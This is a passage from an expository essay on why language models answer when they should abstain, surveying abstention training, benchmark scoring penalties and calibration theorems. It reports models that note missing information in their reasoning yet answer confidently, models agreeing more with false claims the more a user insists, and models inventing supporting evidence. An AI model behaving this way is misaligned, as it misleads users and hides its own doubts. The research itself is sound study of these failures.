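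Reasoning models' intermediate reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 reasoning model on problems with missing premises, which raised its abstention rate on such problems from 21.1% to 63.6%. After this training, the model's reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases. If the model abstained only when it had identified the gap, it identified the gap but answered anyway in about 14% of cases, and answered without identifying it in another 22%.

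Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning but then continued, often repeatedly attempting a solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

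*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. For example, it may silently replace a false premise with a true one, or treat a question without an agreed answer as a question about public opinion. This could explain the 22% of cases in Gu's experiment in which the model did not detect the gap. It fits less well with the 14% in which the model had already named the missing information in its reasoning.

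The evidence for training as a cause is stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its post-training and saw abstention fall at the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. They suspect that such rewards favor definite replies because every training problem has a solution. Changing the rewards also changed the behavior. Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it, and to stop if it isn't. Once these models identified missing information, they abstained almost every time. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether information was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. However, their training and test questions, though different, came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned to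 recognize those benchmarks' incomplete problems.

Reasoning can help with faulty questions that presuppose a false claim. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions around some 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and compared models with reasoning switched on and with it switched off or reduced. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, although the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. One plausible reason reasoning helps with some faulty questions and not others is that a model can use it to recall facts that contradict a false claim, but not to recall a detail missing from the question, such as the weight of a particular dog.

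Language models also answer when they should stop, but for a different reason. MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera because it lacked general knowledge about the illness. Language models usually have such knowledge, and they often write down what information is missing, then answer anyway. Cyc's remedy of adding more facts would therefore help them little. Training that rewards them for stopping when information is missing has already helped more.

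### Leaving the limits to the user

McCarthy's audience expected the doctor to supply the common sense that MYCIN lacked. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves the same task to its users, most of whom have no specialist training in the subject they ask about.

People can do part of this task. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether each of several short questions had a definite answer, and analyzed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. The volunteers recognized unanswerable questions well above chance and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. They also abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models. But the researchers had shown them examples of both kinds beforehand, so the volunteers were looking for gaps, unlike the dog owner who forgets to mention the weight.

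Users are less likely to catch a false claim that they already believe. Sathyanathan and colleagues phrased each claim at five levels of conviction, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. The more strongly a question assumed the claim, the more often the models agreed with it, whether or not it was true. At the strongest level, even models with reasoning failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims. Users who express the most confidence in a false claim are therefore the least likely to be corrected. A doctor could give MYCIN a wrong fact, but could not make it produce new evidence for that fact by insisting.

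Users may get no warning from the model's tone either. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that with reasoning on, the models gave fewer neutral responses, and their responses were generally more confident and persuasive, for both true and false claims. They also read 240 responses that supported false claims. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, which a user who reads only the answer would miss. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

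These experiments measure what people can detect and what models write, but not how users decide whether to believe an answer, so they support the ruling only indirectly. How careful or hurried users are may also affect whether they discount a fluent answer or ignore a clear warning.

Users who cannot judge an answer may ask a second model to check it. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

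## Is poor calibration an engineering gap or a limit of principle?

A user who can rely on neither their own knowledge nor a second model needs the first model's confidence to be accurate. Researchers disagree about whether better training can achieve this, or whether some overconfidence will remain whatever developers do. The engineering argument runs as follows:

1. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, guessing scores better than saying "I don't know".
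2. The most influential benchmarks mark answers this way.
3. Developers build models to score well on these benchmarks, so penalties for wrong answers would lead to models that abstain when they should.

The argument for a limit of principle starts from what a system has to work with:

1. A system can draw only on its data and on the assumptions its builders gave it.
2. For some questions, these do not settle the answer.
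3. A system that lacks the answer also cannot reliably report that it lacks it.

Few people would dispute that data leave some questions open. It is doubtful that this makes a system's reports unreliable, because a system could decline to answer, as a student can leave a question blank. Several theorems address whether unreliable reports follow from gaps in the data, and the strength of their support for that conclusion depends on the kind of ignorance involved.

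### Does scoring train models to guess?

Suppose nobody has published a certain person's birthday. A model that guesses a date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that admits ignorance earns nothing. On 1,000 such questions, the guesser scores about 3 points and gives about 997 wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever the test-taker believes. Web search does not change this, since guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing clear.

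"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see whether they gave credit for "I don't know". The benchmarks covered tasks such as science questions, mathematics, following instructions and repairing software. Nine gave no credit. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some false statements gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

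Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes tests where "unknown" is the right answer. But the survey covered the scores that attract attention, and developers quote several of the same benchmarks when they announce new models.

It is harder to show that these benchmarks cause the guessing. A later article by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if models lose a point for each wrong answer, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. With a prompt stating that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Ordinary accuracy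 had made the more careful model look less knowledgeable. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a developer can evidently accept a lower headline score.

The article's main experiment asks whether scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. The researchers took four leading models of early 2026 and added a simple check. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The scores are averages per question:

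| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score if a mistake costs 1, cost not stated | Same, cost stated in prompt | Cost stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring included a penalty, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped by itself, without any retraining, and it helped Grok 4 the most. But these results come from prompting, so they don't show how a model would behave if its developer had trained it under such a penalty from the start.

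Other evidence on training supports the same conclusion, with reservations. Kirichenko's team found that models abstained less after the stage of post-training that rewards verifiably correct answers, and Gu's team increased abstention by changing the reward. In theoretical work, Tan and colleagues find that any confidence reward under which a model never gains by making a deliberate mistake is a weighted average of Kalai's penalties over different thresholds, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. However, Moon's trained models stopped abstaining when the prompt included a single sentence about brevity. Xu and colleagues warn that because few benchmarks reward abstention, models trained on those few may learn the benchmarks instead of the skill. They also warn that too large a reward for declining to answer can make a model decline indiscriminately.

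Results since the 2025 preprint are encouraging but hard to interpret. The best scores on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, rose sharply within about a year, but part of that gain came from models knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 also answered wrongly far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon on the same benchmark, so even with a public penalty, how often a model answers wrongly depends a lot on its developer's choices.

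Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, and a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training without anyone's permission. This weakens the claim that leaderboards are the main obstacle. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Overestimating how many people an elevator can carry may be fatal, while a wrong guess at an acronym is a nuisance. Even a model that perfectly follows a stated confidence threshold has to infer one when the user doesn't provide it.

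### Missing facts

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considers a model that has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects this fact to others, so a model that has not seen it cannot work it out.

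Suppose the training text consists of a million true statements about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else in the text.

1. The next statement from the same source may report a lunch that is missing from the training text. An estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts this probability at the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 20%. If a fifth of the statements so far have reported something that came up only once, further statements will keep bringing new facts at about that rate.
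2. A text predictor that is calibrated to its source has to allow for this, so it gives about 20% of its probability to lunches it has not seen.
3. It cannot tell which of the unseen lunches took place. For each one that did, there are a vast number of plausible ones that did not, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

If such a model writes statements about lunches, about a fifth of them will be false, even though its training text contained no errors. The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

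hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million statements, a million possible falsehoods for each true fact, and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%. With 1,000 statements, the last term rises to 0.22 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

The bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or 0.82. The proof also assumes that all unseen facts are equally likely on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without part of this assumption, the correction grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works better for birthdays because the corresponding term is only 2/364. Under this version, if a model has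 100 million training examples and 20% of them are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated predictor must get at least 18% wrong.

The later proof compares writing with judging. Any text predictor can serve as a crude judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that when half of the statements to be judged are valid, the predictor's error rate as a writer is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. A judge can do no better than chance on birthdays that were absent from the training text, so the predictor will get nearly all of them wrong.

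Better engineering can remove some errors. An old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun came too early in the sentence. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, but a model that uses more of the sentence need not be. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Invented references to articles were among the most notorious hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala's original theorem does not cover them. It concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, and few references do, because authors and journals list the same article in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of these errors, and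 that looking references up in a database could be a remedy.

A program can avoid the bound by abstaining. One that answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood. But it predicts text poorly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date and give it. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a text predictor from stating falsehoods, because it would learn to write those words as often as the people in the text did, and their gaps in knowledge differ from its own.

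"Calibrated" in the theorem's title therefore means that the model produces each statement about as often as the statement occurs in text, not that its stated confidence is accurate. A model could accurately give a confidence of 1 in 365 that an unpublished birthday is March 7. The theorem shows that a model cannot work out some answers, but it gives no reason why the model could not say so, as people can when asked about an unrecorded birthday.

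### Uncertain outcomes

Calibration in the user's sense also has limits, which statisticians worked out using weather forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them after each day's weather, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must also be certain of being calibrated on any subset of days that a rule can pick out in advance, such as days that follow a wet one.

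Suppose one forecaster is convinced that it rains on 90% of days, regardless of earlier weather, and another is convinced that it rains on 10%. Both are coherent, and each is certain that the record will match their own forecasts, but at least one of them is wrong. A coherent forecaster also cannot believe that their 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, because they would already have changed those forecasts to 60%. The only way to find such an error is to compare the forecasts with what happened.

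David Oakes replied in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no method of calculating forecasts from past weather can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. If it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however cleverly the forecaster learns from past weather.

Real weather does not react to forecasts, but some other things people forecast do. For example, a published estimate that a bank will probably survive may stop its customers from withdrawing their money. People who look for questions that a chatbot will answer confidently but wrongly are also a little like the malicious climate.

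In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way around Oakes's result. If the forecaster chooses between forecasts at random, and the climate cannot foresee the draw, calibration is possible in the long run against any weather. Foster later published a simple method. The forecaster divides the scale into ranges, such as 30–40% and 40–50%, and keeps a record for each. Suppose the two records show these errors:

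- after forecasts of 30–40%, it has rained on 6 more days than a rate of 40% would give
- after forecasts of 40–50%, it has rained on 3 fewer days than a rate of 40% would give

In this example, the lower of two neighboring ranges has had too much rain, with an error of 6, and the upper has had too little, with an error of 3. Rain tomorrow would worsen the lower range's record if the forecaster used that range, but improve the upper range's record if the forecaster used the upper one. Dry weather would do the opposite. The forecaster picks the lower range with probability 1/3 and the upper with probability 2/3. Because 1/3 × 6 equals 2/3 × 3, the expected harm and improvement, weighted by the existing errors, cancel whether or not it rains. If no range has an acceptable record, two neighboring ranges with errors in these directions must exist, because the lowest range can only have had too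 much rain and the highest only too little. With ten ranges and 10,000 days, the observed frequencies will on average lie no more than about 3 percentage points outside their ranges.

The forecaster in this method knows nothing about weather. This supports the engineering view, because it means that ignorance of a subject doesn't prevent calibration. It also means that a calibrated record, like Program A's at the invented hospital, is weak evidence of knowledge.

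The guarantee holds only if the forecaster learns each day whether it rained, and a chatbot seldom gets feedback on whether its answer about a treaty was right. For this kind of ignorance, fixing poor calibration is mostly a matter of collecting outcomes and using them. The same is true for people, and Dawid's and Oakes's results apply to them as much as to programs.

### Uncertainty about the probability

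The outcome of a forecast can correct a probability, but it is much less useful for correcting second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. This uncertainty is small for a coin tossed 1,000 times and large for a coin nobody has examined. Some machine-learning researchers hoped to train a model to report both the probability and the uncertainty about it. The model gives a distribution over the possible probabilities, narrow if it has good evidence and wide if it has little. Training minimizes a loss, as it does for ordinary forecasts.

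Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that the usual losses do not lead a model to represent its uncertainty accurately. One common approach averages an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score, over the model's distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses. A model that assigns all its probability to a bias of exactly 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.21 on those tosses. A Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely would still consider a wide range of biases possible, and would score about 0.23, which is worse. Because any spread adds to the loss, a model minimises it by being completely certain, however few tosses there are.

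Researchers had tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight λ that the engineer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated the result with the Brier score. The table converts their figures into the effective number of biases, out of 1,000 equally spaced ones, that the model still treats as possible. The last row gives the ordinary Bayesian answer for comparison:

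| Weight λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 1,000 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 29 | 3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 595 | 63 | 7 | 61 |
| 10 | 995 | 292 | 29 | 183 |
| Bayesian | about 570 | 65 | 7 | 29 |

With λ at 0.5, the model's answers for the fair coin are close to the Bayesian ones, but its uncertainty about the biased coin is twice what it should be. With λ at 0.1, its answer for the biased coin is right, but its answers for the fair coin are too confident. For the Brier score, the correct λ is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the coin's true chance of heads, so an engineer would need to know p, the quantity the model is meant to learn, to choose λ.

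Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no loss can reward honest reports of second-order uncertainty the way the Brier score rewards honest reports of ordinary probabilities. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair and another considers every bias equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5. If a loss depends only on the report and on one toss, both people expect the same loss from any given report. Any report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, so the loss cannot encourage them to give different reports.

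Scoring forecasts of several tosses together avoids this problem. Someone who is sure the coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while someone who considers every bias equally likely gives it 1/3, and a long enough record of such pairs shows which forecasts are better. Bayesian methods also avoid it, since they do not learn second-order uncertainty from a loss. But they need a starting distribution, and there is no true value to check the result against, because second-order uncertainty describes what the learner knows, not the coin.

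The theorem therefore rules out one popular training method, but not second-order uncertainty itself. It applies to any forecaster rewarded for single outcomes, including people. A manager who pays a weather forecaster according to whether it rained has no way to reward an honest answer to "How sure are you about your 70%?" A question about the year of a treaty is a particularly hard case because it has only one answer and can't be repeated like a coin toss.

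### Unmodelled possibilities

A program could handle an unlisted disease safely if it detected that the patient was unlike those in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A classifier trained on some categories has to sort new examples into those categories and flag any that belong to none of them, without having been trained on examples of the second kind.

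In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a program can learn to recognise examples unlike those it was trained on. By their standard, as the training data grow, the program's performance must approach the best that its type of classifier could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar examples are like. They prove that no method meets this standard without restrictions on the familiar and unfamiliar examples.

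A program trained on thousands of patients with tuberculous or bacterial meningitis might be used at two hospitals. At the first, every patient with a certain set of findings has one of those two diseases. At the second, most patients with the same findings have fungal meningitis. The program has the same training data at both hospitals, so it must treat these patients the same way, and more data of the same kind would not change that. If it flags them as having neither disease, it is wrong at the first hospital, and if it accepts them as having one of the two, it is mostly wrong at the second.

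The obstacle in this example is overlap, meaning that the same findings can belong to a familiar or an unfamiliar disease. Fang and colleagues found that learning can fail even without overlap. For a standard type of neural network, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but there are far too many of them for it to give any practical assurance about a language model.

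The same paper gives conditions under which detection can succeed, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. Builders can also use whatever they know about what the unfamiliar examples will look like. Fang and colleagues advise designing different methods for different situations instead of looking for a universal one. Their results are the strongest support so far for the argument that there is a limit, because they show that a system may lack the answer and have no sign that it lacks it. A doctor who has seen only two forms of meningitis would have the same problem with a third that looks identical.

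Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that the usual models of knowledge in economics and logic cannot represent unawareness. These models start from a list of possible states of the world. A claim corresponds to the states in which it is true, and an agent knows the claim if it is true in every state the agent has not ruled out. Belief networks and Dempster-Shafer theory also start from such lists.

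Their proof requires three things of an agent who is unaware of a claim, for example that the patient has fungal meningitis:

1. The agent does not know the claim, and does not know that it does not know it.
2. The agent never knows that it is unaware of this particular claim.
3. The agent is also unaware of its own unawareness.

Suppose that an agent is unaware of the fungal form. The third condition implies that it is also unaware of being unaware. The first condition then implies that it does not know that it does not know about its unawareness. But the second condition makes "the agent does not know about its unawareness" true in every state on the list, and an agent in a standard model knows everything that is true in every state. The agent would have to both know this claim and not know it, so it cannot be unaware of anything.

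Dropping the rule that agents know whatever is true in every state can avoid the contradiction. But Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that if agents still know the consequences of what they know, an agent who is unaware of a single thing knows nothing.

People know some things and are unaware of many others, so the theorem limits a way of describing minds rather than minds themselves. Later researchers avoided this limit by giving each agent its own list of states, poorer than the theorist's. The theorist can then describe what the agent's list is missing, but this does not give the agent a way to see it.

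A language model has no fixed list of diseases, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It can discuss the possibility that a patient has an illness unknown to medicine, but it has no facts about that illness. The doctors who treated the first victims of Legionnaires' disease in 1976 also knew nothing about its cause. Investigators noticed that the patients had attended the same convention in Philadelphia, tested for known causes without success, and after about six months found a new bacterium in lung tissue.
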